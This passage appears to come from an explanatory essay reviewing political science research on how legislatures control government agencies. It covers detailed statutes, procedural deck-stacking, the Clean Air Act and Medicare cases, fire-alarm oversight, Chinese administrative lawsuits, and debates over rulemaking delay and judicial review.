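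The score gives every provision the same weight, so authority over the wording of a form could count as much as authority over a national pollution standard. Epstein and O'Halloran's choice to study important laws also matters. Shaffer (2021) analysed nearly all the national laws passed from 1990 to 2014 and measured how complicated their arrangements for implementation were. These arrangements were more complicated under divided government for important laws, but not for everyday ones. Shaffer's measure differs from Epstein and O'Halloran's, but the result suggests that their finding may not apply to most legislation. Legislators may not think it worth the effort to limit an agency's discretion over a minor programme.

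### Medicaid laws in the states

Many state legislatures lack the ample staff and full-time members that Congress has, which makes the states a better place to study whether legislators can write the detailed laws they want. Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001), in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, compared state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Every state takes part in Medicaid, and all were under pressure to change it in the mid-1990s because its total cost rose from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996.

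Huber and colleagues measured control by counting the new words about Medicaid's medical care that each of 48 states enacted in 1995 and 1996. The average was 24,681, but South Dakota added only 216 and California 277,496. Alaska, for example, used about 600 words to tell its health department to design at least two pilot projects in managed care, in which an organisation coordinates a patient's treatment, and let the department decide who would have to take part. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words on similar projects, and specified who should enrol, when the agency could turn people away, and where clinics should be.

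The study proposed that four things affect how much detail legislators write:

- Conflict between the legislature and the governor gives legislators a reason to limit an agency that the governor influences.
- Conflict between the two chambers makes this harder, because the chamber on the governor's side will resist the limits.
- Legislators need time and skill to write detailed laws. Huber and colleagues used legislators' pay to measure this, since badly paid members usually have other jobs and leave sooner.
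- Legislators who can control the agency in some other way have less need for detail. Some states let the legislature veto an agency's rules after it has made them.

The results supported all four. Statutes were longer when the government was divided and both chambers opposed the governor, when the legislature was more professional, and when it had no easy alternative such as a legislative veto. The last result suggests that legislators treat writing detailed statutes before an agency acts and correcting the agency afterward as substitutes.

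Huber and Shipan (2002) developed the same argument in *The Design of Laws Across Separation of Powers Systems*, a chapter of their book *Deliberate Discretion?*. Another chapter, *Legislation, Agency Policymaking, and Medicaid in Michigan*, followed Michigan, where the number of people eligible for Medicaid grew by nearly 25 percent between 1990 and 1994. They concluded that divided government was important there too. According to Wikisum's *Deliberate discretion*, an anonymous student's notes on the book, longer statutes generally contained more instructions about what to do than about how to decide it. If so, state legislators were relying more on specific policy than on procedure, in line with the 1989 ranking.

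A law may be longer because it does more, not because it leaves less to officials. A law that sets up three programmes in 3,000 words could leave more to officials than one that sets up a single programme in 2,000. Huber and colleagues tried to allow for this by including each state's Medicaid spending per person, and they checked the word counts against their own reading of dozens of laws. Full-time legislators may also write longer laws on every subject, whether or not they distrust an agency. But Huber and colleagues expected legislators' pay to affect the length of laws only when the government was divided, and a general habit of writing long laws would not produce that pattern.

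Later research has used computers to analyze the text of laws. *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* uses grammatical analysis to identify who must do what in each provision, which is closer to the concept of discretion than a word count. It reports that state laws became more detailed after reforms made agencies more independent, and that legislatures delegated more to governors under unified government. Farhang (2021) found that Congress wrote regulatory policy in more detail when it relied on lawsuits to carry out the policy, either alongside agencies or instead of them.

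### Detailed laws and obedient agencies

Together, these studies are good evidence that legislators limit an agency's discretion when they have the means to do so and expect the agency to disagree with them. But Epstein and O'Halloran measured provisions and constraints, and Huber and Shipan measured the length of statutes. These measures describe how legislators write laws and do not show whether agencies obeyed them. An agency may ignore a detailed statute for years if nobody sues, or follow a vague one faithfully because its officials agree with it.

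Comparing drift under detailed and vague laws would not show whether detail reduces drift, because legislators write the most detail when they expect trouble. Drift could therefore be more common under detailed laws even if the detail reduces it. Divided government complicates the comparison further because it may increase both detail and drift. Conflict between the branches gives Congress more reason to write detailed statutes. Boushey and McGrath (2016) expect it also to give officials more opportunities to make policy themselves, since politicians find it harder to pass laws of their own.

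A better test would compare one agency's decisions before and after Congress narrowed its discretion, with the same officials and president in office. It would also have to count the cases in which the new rule fitted the facts badly. Otherwise a law that eliminated drift could look like a success even if it left the coalition worse off than the drift had.

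## Procedures that favour chosen interests

*Deck-stacking* means designing an agency's procedures and structure to favour chosen groups. McCubbins and colleagues saw it as the fallback for a coalition that can't write the right policy into a statute. The coalition can't foresee every pesticide, for example, but it knows whether it wants to protect farm workers or growers.

Deck-stacking avoids some of the drawbacks of a fixed rule, because the agency can still respond to new facts. Legislators influence which facts reach the agency and who can challenge it if it ignores those facts.

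### How each procedure changes the outcome

The *burden of proof* determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an agency has to decide which of 100 products can be sold. The evidence shows that 30 are safe and 10 are harmful, but is inconclusive for the other 60. Makers can sell 30 products if they must prove safety, but 90 if the agency must prove harm. The agency is equally honest and has the same evidence in both cases, so the difference of 60 products comes from the rule alone.

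The burden of proof also affects who looks for more evidence. When makers must prove that a product is safe, they can't sell it until the question is settled, so they have a reason to pay for tests. When the agency must prove that a product is dangerous, the maker can sell it in the meantime, and a test can only put those sales at risk. The agency then has to find the evidence itself or rely on groups that want the product banned, even though the maker probably knows most about it. McCubbins and colleagues gave the example of American law in 1989, when companies had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, but the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before keeping it off the market. They expected the choice of who bears the burden to shift influence between chemical companies and environmentalists.

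The *standard of evidence* determines how much proof is enough. Suppose weak studies suggest that 25 of the 60 unsettled products are safe and 20 are harmful, and nobody has studied the other 15. Whichever side has the burden of proof can meet it with these studies under a lenient standard, but not under a strict one.

| Who has the burden | Products sold under a strict standard | Products sold under a lenient standard |
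|---|---|---|
| Makers must prove safety | 30 | 55 |
| The agency must prove harm | 90 | 70 |

A strict standard helps the makers if the agency has the burden of proof and hurts them if they have it. The burden matters much less under a lenient standard, because it then decides the outcome only for the 15 products that nobody has studied.

*Standing* is the right to challenge a decision in court. If only manufacturers have standing, the agency risks a lawsuit when it bans a product but not when it approves one. Officials who dislike losing in court will therefore collect more evidence before a ban than before an approval. If consumer groups can also sue, officials need good evidence for both decisions.

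*Agency resources* affect how much an agency must rely on other people's information. Suppose thorough tests would show that 15 of the 60 unsettled products are harmful and the other 45 are safe, and the agency must prove harm to the strict standard. Without a research budget, it leaves all 15 on sale. If it can afford to test 20 products picked at random, it will find about 5 of the harmful ones. If it can test all 60, it will find all 15. A legislator can therefore help the makers by cutting the research budget, without changing the safety rules.

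*Subsidies for participation* help groups that would otherwise not take part. Suppose a proposed rule would earn each of five firms $800,000 and cost each of a million customers $5. The customers would lose $5 million in total, and the firms would gain $4 million. But if expert evidence costs $50,000 to prepare, any of the firms would pay for it and no single customer would. A $50,000 grant to a consumer group would let the agency hear the customers' evidence as well.

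These choices reinforce one another. McCubbins and colleagues compared two agencies. One has money for its own research, can pay poorly organised groups to take part, and faces lenient review in court. The other has little money and must meet a high standard in court. They expected the second to depend far more on well-organised interests, since it needs a lot of evidence and can't produce it itself.

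### Mirroring, favouritism and autopilot

McCubbins and colleagues made three predictions about how legislators design agencies. The first is that an agency's procedures will *mirror* the politics that produced the statute. Groups that were active in the debate will get some role in the agency's decisions, so that officials face much the same pressures as the legislators did.

The second prediction is that the procedures will favour the coalition's own constituents over other groups that the policy affects. This is in slight tension with the first prediction, because a perfect mirror would also protect the groups that lost. Both can hold if the procedures reproduce the groups' unequal strength as well as their presence. But it is hard to say how much influence each group should have on this view, so an observer can explain almost any mixture of rights afterwards, as mirroring if the losing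 groups got some rights and as favouritism if they got none.

The third is that policy will run on *autopilot*, meaning that if the favoured groups change their minds, the agency will change its policy without Congress having to pass a new law. Suppose a statute gives growers a strong role in decisions about pesticides. At first they want cheap and powerful chemicals. Twenty years later their customers insist on food without residues, so the growers ask for tighter limits. The agency tightens the limits, and the legislators who represent growers are content.

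On this view, drift is a problem only when it harms the constituents of someone in the coalition. McCubbins and colleagues added that if a favoured group declines and stops using its rights, politicians are unlikely to care that policy has moved. That seems right if the group disappears, but it is less convincing if someone else inherits the rights. If a few large companies buy up the small farms, for example, they may take over the growers' role in the procedure and use it for purposes the original coalition would have opposed.

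### The Clean Air Act

McCubbins and colleagues applied these ideas to the Clean Air Act. The 1970 version required the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on air pollution. The EPA also had to set standards for new factories, based on the best proven technology. The states had to write plans for meeting the national limits, including the rules for existing factories.

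The law did not clearly address places where the air was already cleaner than the limits required. The EPA decided that states could let the air in these places get dirtier as long as it stayed within the limits. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal judge in Washington ruled that the EPA had to reject any state plan that allowed clean air to deteriorate significantly. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1973, which left the ruling in force.

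McCubbins and colleagues believe the judge imposed a policy that Congress had not agreed on. The judge relied partly on a 1970 Senate committee report, which they read as demanding only the best available pollution controls. But the report also said that air quality should not be allowed to deteriorate unless there was no available alternative, so the judge's reading was at least reasonable. The better evidence for their view is that Congress argued about the policy for five years after the ruling, which would be odd if it had settled the question in 1970.

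The court had not defined "significant", so the EPA did. Its 1974 rules divided areas with clean air into three classes. In class I, almost any increase in pollution counted as significant. Class II allowed for moderate growth, and class III allowed pollution to rise to the national limit. States could move an area to another class with the EPA's approval. Companies needed permission to build plants in any of nineteen industries, and had to use the best available controls. The limits on deterioration covered only sulphur dioxide and particles such as soot.

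The 1974 rules protected old factories as well as clean air. Controlling pollution is usually cheaper in a new plant than in an old one, so a company in an industrial city might have saved money by moving to a region with clean air, where it could pollute more before it reached the national limit. But under the rules, the new plant faced requirements almost as strict as those in the city.

McCubbins and colleagues inferred from this that the House liked the new policy more than the Senate did. In 1977, 22 of the 43 members of the House committee in charge came from the industrial Northeast and Midwest. On the Senate committee, 9 of the 15 members came from largely rural states, such as Wyoming and Alaska, where strict rules for clean areas could hold back growth. The Nixon administration asked Congress to overturn the ruling, but Congress didn't. A compromise bill died on the last day of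 the 1976 session. The law that passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the EPA's 1974 rules. The spatial model predicts this outcome when a policy moves towards one chamber, which can then block its reversal.

Much of the debate in 1976 and 1977 was about procedure. The House made most of the proposals, and few of them survived negotiation with the Senate:

| Subject | What the House proposed | What Congress enacted in 1977 |
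|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to survive court review | "Substantial evidence", a stricter test than "arbitrary and capricious" | No change |
| Public hearings | Cross-examination of witnesses | Written rebuttals |
| Written record | Detailed files and fuller explanations for EPA rules | Adopted in part, but not for the EPA's review of state plans |
| Vetoes in Congress | Either chamber could veto an EPA rule by itself | Dropped |
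| Lawyers | The EPA could defend its rules in the appeals courts | The Justice Department kept control, but EPA lawyers gained a formal role |
| Warranties on car pollution controls | 18 months or 18,000 miles, with longer warranties only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed | Two years or 24,000 miles, with no veto for the commission |

McCubbins and colleagues argued that elaborate procedures favour established industries. Existing companies have much of the information the EPA needs, and they can afford lawyers to present it. A rule for new factories will cover many that haven't been built yet, and these are less likely to have anyone to speak for them. The Senate's insistence on a simple review of state plans fits this argument, because those plans contained most of the rules for existing factories, and a simple review gave the owners of those factories fewer chances to object.

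The dispute over lawyers concerned the president's influence. The Justice Department, which has close ties to the president, had represented the EPA in the *Sierra Club* case and defended the agency's refusal to protect clean areas. The political scientist R. Shep Melnick has suggested that the EPA wanted to protect these areas from the start and gave way under pressure from the administration. If so, members of the House who liked the court's policy had good reason to want the EPA to choose its own arguments.

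The warranty dispute is the clearest case of a procedure designed for a particular group. The 1970 law made car manufacturers guarantee their pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles. Manufacturers were expected to respond by requiring owners to have the controls serviced by authorised dealers, and independent mechanics feared that they would lose much of their ordinary repair work too. The Federal Trade Commission had already warned the EPA that long warranties could harm competition, so the House proposal to let the commission block them was almost certain to keep warranties short. A senator from Texas offered a similar amendment on behalf of 400,000 independent repair shops, but it failed by 51 votes to 45.

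Congress also created a National Commission on Air Quality to study the policy for clean areas, among other subjects. The two chambers disagreed about its membership. The 1976 Senate bill gave four of sixteen seats to state governors, which would have given the states a way to check the EPA. The final law provided for eleven members, four of them senior members of the two congressional committees and seven appointed by the president. No more than a third could have an interest in a business the Act regulated.

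### Whether the case tests the theory

McCubbins and colleagues call the history of air pollution law a natural experiment for "illustrating and testing" their ideas. It works well as an illustration. Legislators plainly cared about procedures because of their effects on policy, and they argued over evidence, lawyers and commission seats with particular constituents in mind. The warranty proposal would be hard to explain by fairness and efficiency alone.

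The case is a much weaker test of whether procedures prevent an agency from drifting, because the change in policy came from a judge, and the EPA had at first kept to what McCubbins and colleagues regard as the original bargain. Most of the proposed procedures also failed, so the coalition mostly didn't secure procedures that favoured its interests. McCubbins and colleagues explain that other legislators recognised the threat to their own aims and blocked the proposals. This is plausible, and it supports the claim that politicians understand what procedures do.

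The bills are also a weak test of the theory, because McCubbins and colleagues use them both to infer what each chamber wanted and to show that it chose procedures to match. In 1970 the House proposed to give the EPA more freedom than the Senate did, which they take as a sign that the House wanted strict regulation. In 1977 it proposed to burden the EPA with more elaborate procedures, which they take as a sign that it wanted to protect established industry. Both readings may be correct, since they believe the House wanted both things, but the theory can accommodate opposite proposals from the same chamber.

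Some details also fit the argument poorly. McCubbins and colleagues say that groups representing established industries supported the House's procedural changes at hearings. They cite three witnesses, but only one came from a steel company. The other two represented associations of home builders and shopping centres, whose members had an obvious interest in new construction. The Senate votes are a bigger problem. In 1976 Senator William Scott of Virginia proposed that nothing in the Act should require standards stricter than the national limits while the new commission did its study. This would have suspended the policy for clean areas, at least temporarily, and the Senate rejected it 74 to 17.

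Few senators voted to suspend the court's policy, which is strange if most of them disliked it. They may have thought that the House would block the change anyway, or the policy may have gained supporters since 1972. The Senate also may never have disliked the policy as much as its members' home states suggest. McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that many observers believed the Senate wanted tougher environmental laws than the House did. If those observers were right, the stalemate needs a different explanation.

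A real test would involve taking procedures that Congress did enact, identifying in advance the groups they were meant to help, and checking whether the agency's decisions moved in those groups' favour.

### Medicare and the doctors who faced cuts

The political scientist Steven Balla carried out a closer test in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), using a reform of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Medicare had based its payments on what doctors customarily charged, which paid generously for surgery and other procedures compared with ordinary consultations. Congress replaced this system with a fee schedule based on the resources each service required. The change was meant to benefit family doctors and others who spend most of their time examining and advising patients, while many surgeons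 and other specialists could expect lower fees.

The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, had to turn the reform into a list of fees. It published a proposal in 1991, took comments, and issued the final rule that November. Balla found that the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to help. If notice and comment favoured the coalition's chosen constituents, the agency should have responded most to the intended beneficiaries.

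This is good evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which notice and comment reliably gives the advantage to the groups a statute favours. The result makes sense because notice and comment is open to everyone, so the losers from a reform can use it as easily as the winners, and may have more reason to. A specialist who expects to lose a large part of his income will probably write a longer letter than a family doctor who is broadly happy with the proposal.

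The finding is less damaging to the idea that Congress can stack the deck with a procedure designed for the purpose, because Congress did not invent notice and comment for the Medicare reform. It could have stacked the deck better with, for example, a rule that gave family doctors a majority on a panel that set the fees. McCubbins and colleagues could also reply that the specialists were part of the politics of enactment, and that mirroring gives them some protection. But this reply shows how much the first two predictions can conflict. If good results for either the winners or the losers support the theory, the Medicare case can't count against it.

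Balla warned that his results do not necessarily mean that Congress had little influence over the agency. The statute had already settled the main change, from payments based on customary charges to payments based on resources, before anyone sent in a comment. The agency could give way to specialists on many details and still carry out most of the reform. Congress also kept legislating. In the late 1990s the president of the American Academy of Family Physicians told a U.S. Senate hearing that a recent budget law required Medicare to base its payments for the costs of running a practice on resources too. The deadline was 2002, a decade after the fee schedule took effect. For this part of the reform, family doctors were relying on a specific instruction in a statute.

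### Seats on advisory committees

Legislators can favour a group more selectively through advisory committees, because seats are limited. Federal agencies use these panels of outsiders for advice on subjects such as drug safety and drinking water, and a statute can specify who must be on them. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments, for example, created a seven-member scientific committee to review the EPA's air quality standards. It had to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone who represented state pollution agencies. If the EPA proposed a rule that differed in an important way from the committee's recommendations, it had to explain why.

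In *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla and Wright (2001) found that the membership of the council that advises the EPA on drinking water broadly reflected the interests active when Congress debated drinking water law. This supports the prediction about mirroring. In Balla's earlier study, the Medicare procedure let anyone comment, and the agency listened most to people whom the reform would hurt. On the drinking water council, where somebody had to choose the members, the balance of interests stayed closer to the one in Congress.

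The study covers only one council, however, and a seat does not guarantee influence, because officials can ignore a committee's advice. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented. This makes crude deck-stacking harder, but a council with a mixture of interests may therefore show only that the agency obeyed the law. Stronger evidence would come from decisions on which the council's members disagreed with the EPA's staff, especially if the EPA changed its plans after hearing from the members whom the enacting coalition had favoured.

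### Procedures as a way to learn

*An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (de Figueiredo, Spiller and Urbiztondo, 1999) offers a rival account, in which procedures are used to gather information from interest groups. These groups know more than the government, but they also have a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose an agency proposes to ban a solvent, and each firm that uses it says the ban would cost it $10 million. This is true for some firms, but others would lose only $1 million. If comments are free, all the firms will make the same claim and the agency will learn nothing. But suppose the agency will consider a firm's objection only if it comes with an engineering study that costs $2 million. A firm that would lose $10 million will pay for the study if it thinks the study has a good chance of changing the agency's mind, while a firm that would lose $1 million won't. The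 agency can then learn something from who objects, even before it reads the studies.

On this account, an expensive procedure may be useful because it is expensive. A subsidy that paid for every firm's study would make objections cheap again and remove the signal. But the signal works only for groups that can afford to send it. A small workshop that the ban would ruin may not have $2 million, and the agency could mistake its silence for indifference. The agency could also misread the silence of the million customers in the earlier example, who stood to lose more in total than the firms stood to gain.

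The two accounts are hard to tell apart because the same procedure can fit both. A requirement for detailed evidence, for example, gives the agency better information and also gives an advantage to companies that can produce it. The difference should be clearest in how legislators treat their opponents. Legislators who want to stack the deck should make participation easy for their friends and difficult for everyone else. Those who want to learn have less use for a friend who supports the agency's proposal whatever the facts are. They gain more from a group that would be expected to object, because its agreement would be informative, or from two rival groups that can check each other's claims.

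Balla's result fits the informational account fairly well. The doctors who faced cuts had the strongest reason to check the proposed fees and point out errors, so an agency that wanted accurate fees would have paid attention to them. But these doctors also had the most reason to complain, so an agency that only wanted to avoid conflict might have done the same. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to read the comments and see whether the agency raised fees where doctors supplied good evidence about their work, or wherever enough of them objected.

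## Delay, disclosure and outside monitors

Besides favouring chosen groups, procedures can stop an agency from presenting politicians with a finished decision. A new policy is hard to undo if one member of the coalition prefers it, and McCubbins and colleagues add that it soon gains supporters outside government, such as companies that have spent money to comply. If the agency has to announce its plans and then wait, politicians hear about a departure from the original policy while that policy is still in force.

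A warning doesn't remove the president's veto. If the bargain is at 5 and the president at 8 on the line used earlier, he would veto a bill to stop a move to 7 as readily as a bill to reverse it. McCubbins and colleagues think prevention is easier because nobody yet knows which way the agency will go, so the House, the Senate and the president can agree to forbid all departures from the bargain, including some that each would have liked.

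### Appropriations riders

Congress can also act early through *appropriations riders*, clauses in spending bills that block particular rules, cases or investigations. Because one spending bill covers many programmes, Congress can use it to pass an agreement that would fail if each item were voted on separately.

Suppose agencies are working on three rules. The first would benefit the House by 3 units and harm the Senate and the president by 2 each. The second would favour the Senate in the same way, and the third would favour the president. A ban on any one rule fails because whoever gains from that rule blocks the ban. If a single bill stops all three rules, the House, the Senate and the president each avoid 4 units of harm and lose 3 units of benefit, so they all accept it.

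Wiseman and Wright (2020), in *Chevron, State Farm, and the Impact of Judicial Doctrine on Bureaucratic Policymaking*, point out that a rider can keep an agency from making a rule but can't easily get it to adopt the policy Congress wants. They are also sceptical of the Congressional Review Act, which lets both chambers vote to disapprove a new rule, because the president can veto the disapproval. Before 2017 Congress had used the Act successfully only once, in 2001, to cancel a Clinton administration rule on workplace injuries shortly after George W. Bush took office. This fits the spatial model, because the president who would have protected the rule had just left office.

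### From notice to review

Each stage of rulemaking gives legislators some information and some chance to act on it:

| Stage | What a legislator can learn | What a legislator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The proposed text and the main evidence for it | Write to the agency, or alert the groups affected |
| Comment | Who objects, and why | Hold a hearing, or seek a rider |
| Final rule and record | The agency's reasons and its replies to critics | Seek a vote to disapprove the rule |
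| Court review | Weaknesses in the agency's reasoning | Press the agency for changes if the court sends the rule back |

An agency must start again if its final rule strays too far from the proposal, which makes the warning more reliable. Without this requirement, an agency could propose something mild, attract few objections, and then issue a strict rule that nobody had seen. Courts also readily overturn a decision that an agency made before it heard the evidence. McCubbins and colleagues believe this discourages officials from recruiting supporters for a new policy in advance.

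The stages can take many years. In July 1969 the federal road safety agency proposed that cars should protect people who don't fasten a seat belt, with airbags or automatic belts. It issued a rule in 1971, but car manufacturers sued and a court sent the rule back because the required tests were not objective enough. President Ford's transportation secretary then promised the manufacturers that he wouldn't issue a rule if they built a trial fleet. President Carter's secretary issued one anyway in 1977, and the Reagan administration rescinded it in 1981 before it took effect. A challenge to the rescission reached the Supreme Court in 1983, fourteen years after the proposal, and the requirement had not yet applied to any car.

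Delay gives Congress ample warning, but it also protects whatever policy is in force, which may not be the coalition's bargain. If a statute tells an agency to write new rules, the old policy stays in force until the procedures are finished, and the coalition doesn't get what it enacted until then. McCubbins and colleagues' argument for delay works best once the agency has put the bargain into effect and might later move away from it.

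### Fire alarms and police patrols

Publishing a proposal helps Congress only if somebody reads it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways of watching an agency. In a *police patrol*, legislators and their staff look for violations themselves, while in a *fire alarm* system they wait for the people affected to complain.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year and 20 of them depart from the bargain. A committee with enough staff to check 50 decisions at random will find one of the 20 on average. The people hurt by those decisions probably know about most of them, and they do the work of finding out themselves. A legislator also earns their gratitude by taking up their complaint, but earns none by inspecting 49 decisions that turn out to be fine.

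On this view, a Congress that holds few hearings may prefer to wait for complaints. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees also spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees agencies more often and in more ways than scholars had thought. Someone must also act on the complaints that Congress receives. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in an agency's decisions but don't eliminate it.

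### When a complaint is informative

A legislator can learn from a complaint only if the person making it knows the facts and has a reason to report them truthfully. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) addressed a dispute between scholars who assumed that expert officials would always mislead legislators and scholars who assumed that oversight would prevent this. According to Asimow, the pair argued in another article that year that procedures can be useful even if both agencies and constituents may send false signals. Penalties for lying help, as does a third party who can verify what the legislature hears.

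Suppose a company would gain $1 million if Congress stopped a rule. If complaints are free and nobody checks them, the company will say that the rule breaks the original bargain whether or not it does. Now suppose committee staff expose half of all false complaints, and a company caught lying loses the committee's trust. The company will tell the truth if that trust is worth more than $1 million to it. If the staff expose only one false complaint in ten, the trust must be worth more than $9 million. Better checking therefore lets a legislator rely on people who would lose less if they were caught lying.

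Penalties matter less when the complainant and the legislator want the same thing. A legislator who wants to help family doctors can usually believe their association when it says a new fee schedule will hurt them, though it may exaggerate the harm.

Lupia and McCubbins also thought that legislators could learn from what an agency spends on a proposal. Asimow reports an estimate by E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, that a rule took the agency about two years and $2 million even when it was in a hurry. An agency that spends this much presumably expects the rule to make a real difference, so legislators can learn something from its decision to go ahead before anybody complains.

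The difficulty of complaining affects which problems a legislator hears about. *Going the Extra Mile*, a study of complaints against the police in Chicago, examined the sudden relocation of the city's complaint centre, which made complaining harder for some residents than for others. The extra burden deterred people from reporting misconduct, especially those who had asked the police for help. Under the study's model, a higher burden would lower the rate of upheld complaints about failure to provide a service but raise the rate for violations of constitutional rights. If so, an inconvenient complaints office makes slack especially hard to detect, because people whose calls the police ignored may not think it worth crossing the city to complain.

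A statute's opponents can also use fire alarms, since they can comment just as the coalition's supporters can. Asimow adds that it is current legislators who respond, and they may be pleased that an agency has abandoned the original bargain.

### Lawsuits as an autocrat's fire alarm

Rulers who never face an election also need to know what their officials are doing. Ginsburg's *Administrative Law and the Judicial Control of Agents in Authoritarian Regimes* describes three ways to control officials. A ruler can teach them to share the regime's aims, supervise them through a hierarchy, or let outsiders report on them. Imperial Russia relied on supervision. Peter the Great created the office of procurator to watch other officials, and procurators became known as "the eyes of the ruler". Citizens can act as outside monitors by suing officials. Such a lawsuit works as a fire alarm, and a court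 judges whether the complaint has merit.

China's 1989 Administrative Litigation Law made it much easier for citizens to sue government bodies. Ginsburg attributes the law to the weakening of the Communist Party's other controls. Ideology had lost much of its force after the Cultural Revolution, and economic reform gave local officials more freedom, which some used to do business with local entrepreneurs. The number of lawsuits grew by more than 20 percent a year in the 1990s. By the mid-2000s there were about 100,000 a year, and plaintiffs won roughly 15 to 20 percent of them.

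The law did not let citizens challenge general rules or Party decisions, and the courts remained under Party influence. Ginsburg reports that the law was generally understood to constrain low officials but not high ones. This is what one would expect if the law was meant to help the leadership control its agents.

But a ruler can't reserve the courts for useful complaints. A group of law professors from Sichuan sued China's central bank for sex discrimination in hiring, relying on a constitution that Chinese courts do not enforce. They lost, as they must have expected, but they had also run a publicity campaign, and the bank changed its policy. If such cases become too troublesome, a regime can tighten its control of the courts, but it will then learn less about its officials.

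Ginsburg finds some evidence that Chinese agencies changed their behaviour because of the law. The number of lawsuits doesn't show how much they changed, since a rise could mean that officials were behaving worse or that citizens had become more willing to sue. The Chinese case is better evidence about why rulers want fire alarms than about how well the alarms work.

### Cost-benefit analysis and comments in the American states

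When an agency has to estimate what a rule will cost, it also alerts the people who will pay for it. A requirement for economic analysis can therefore work as a fire alarm. It can also give elected executives a chance to intervene, as the White House review of federal rules has done since President Reagan ordered it in 1981.

Neal Woods, a political scientist, surveyed state administrators to test whether such requirements increase political control. He looked at cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Administrators in states that required these analyses thought elected officials had less influence on the content of rules, and the association was strongest for cost-benefit analysis. This may be because agencies can use an analysis to present their choices as technical findings, which legislators find hard to dispute.

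The survey recorded administrators' impressions, which may be wrong, and legislatures may demand analysis because they already have little influence. The result still fits poorly with the theory, which predicts the opposite association.

Another study cast doubt on comments as well as analysis. Shapiro and Borie-Holtz examined 1,707 New Jersey rules from 1998–1999 and 2006–2007. They published the results in 2011 in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. New Jersey had added many procedures over the previous decades, including a 2001 law that widened public notice and hearings.

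About half of the rules received comments, and about half of those received only one or two. Agencies changed 28 percent of the rules after proposing them, mostly in minor ways. Thirty rules received at least 100 comments each, but agencies seem to have made meaningful changes to only three of them. Only four of the thirty had an impact statement with figures for economic effects. The legislature gained the power to veto rules in 1992 but had not used it to cancel one since 1996.

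One of the procedures seems to have worked against the others. An agency that made a substantive change to a proposed rule had to publish it again as a new proposal. This protected people from surprises, but participants in the process told Shapiro and Borie-Holtz that it also discouraged agencies from acting on comments. Agencies revised their proposals slightly less often after the 2001 reforms than before.

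Shapiro and Borie-Holtz conclude that procedural control is unlikely to be very effective if New Jersey is typical. But their figures don't rule out an effect before the published record begins. One official told them that agencies consult the affected groups while drafting and make many changes then. If agencies do this because they expect trouble later, the procedures could be influencing rules at that stage. A fair test would compare early drafts with the published proposals, or compare New Jersey with a state that had not added the procedures. The impact statements are harder to defend, because a statement without figures gives people little warning of a rule's effects.

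### Whether procedures slow rulemaking

If procedures control agencies through delay, they might also stop agencies from doing their work. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity called this the "ossification" of rulemaking. Asimow gives the example of an agency with $20 million to spend on rules that cost $2 million each, which is enough for ten. If new requirements raise the cost to $2.5 million per rule, the agency can write only eight, unless it takes $5 million from other work, such as inspections, to pay for all ten.

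Asimow's evidence comes from California, where agencies had to use full rulemaking procedures even for guidance documents, which explain how an agency interprets its rules. A state office also had to approve each document. Federal agencies can issue guidance without any procedure. Asimow found that the California requirements almost completely stopped agencies from issuing lawful guidance, as they turned to easier substitutes or provided none.

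In 2010, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on federal rules and found little support for it. Agencies were generally still able to issue rules despite procedural requirements, and to issue most of them reasonably quickly. The Yackees reached a similar conclusion in a later article on the years from 1950 to 1990. The law professor Richard Pierce replied to that article, arguing that ossification was real. The New Jersey figures fit the Yackees' findings, since the state's agencies issued about 1,350 rules a year throughout the decade from 1998 to 2007 despite the new procedures.

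Both sides may be right about different rules. Most rules are routine, so a steady total can hide long delays for the few that matter most. A 2018 draft of Wiseman and Wright's article notes that the wait can be substantial, especially for rules with large economic effects. Counts of published rules also miss those that an agency never started because they would have been too much trouble. The evidence is fairly strong that procedures haven't stopped rulemaking as a whole, but we can infer little from it about the large, contested rules that a coalition would most want to watch.

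### Courts as a source of policy change

Procedural control depends on judges to enforce it, and they may have their own aims. A court that moves policy away from a bargain, as McCubbins and colleagues believe happened with the Clean Air Act, can be as hard to correct as an agency that does the same. They thought the Supreme Court would be especially hard to constrain because only new legislation can check it.

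Wiseman and Wright argue that political scientists have underestimated the courts. In *State Farm*, the 1983 airbag case, the Supreme Court held that the Reagan administration had not given adequate reasons for rescinding the rule. An agency must therefore justify reversing a policy with evidence, and can't simply point to an election. Wiseman and Wright see this as an obstacle to autopilot, because even when an agency's favoured groups change their minds, it still has to convince a judge that the facts support a new policy.

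They go further and claim that courts block changes that both elected branches accept. One of their examples is a planned 600-mile natural gas pipeline from West Virginia to North Carolina, partly through national forests. The Forest Service had asked the developer for ten detailed designs to show that it could keep steep slopes stable. In May 2017, three weeks after the Senate confirmed President Trump's agriculture secretary, the Service decided that two were enough. It later exempted the pipeline from thirteen standards in its forest plans. Environmental groups sued, and three appeals judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, unanimously struck down the Service's decision.

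The case shows that a court can stop an agency that has the president's support. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because Wiseman and Wright infer legislators' views mainly from the fact that Republicans controlled both chambers. If Congress had wanted the pipeline badly enough, it could have tried to pass a law approving it. Wiseman and Wright also chose their cases from an administration they describe as short of experienced staff and unusually hasty, so the cases can't show how often courts block a better-prepared agency.

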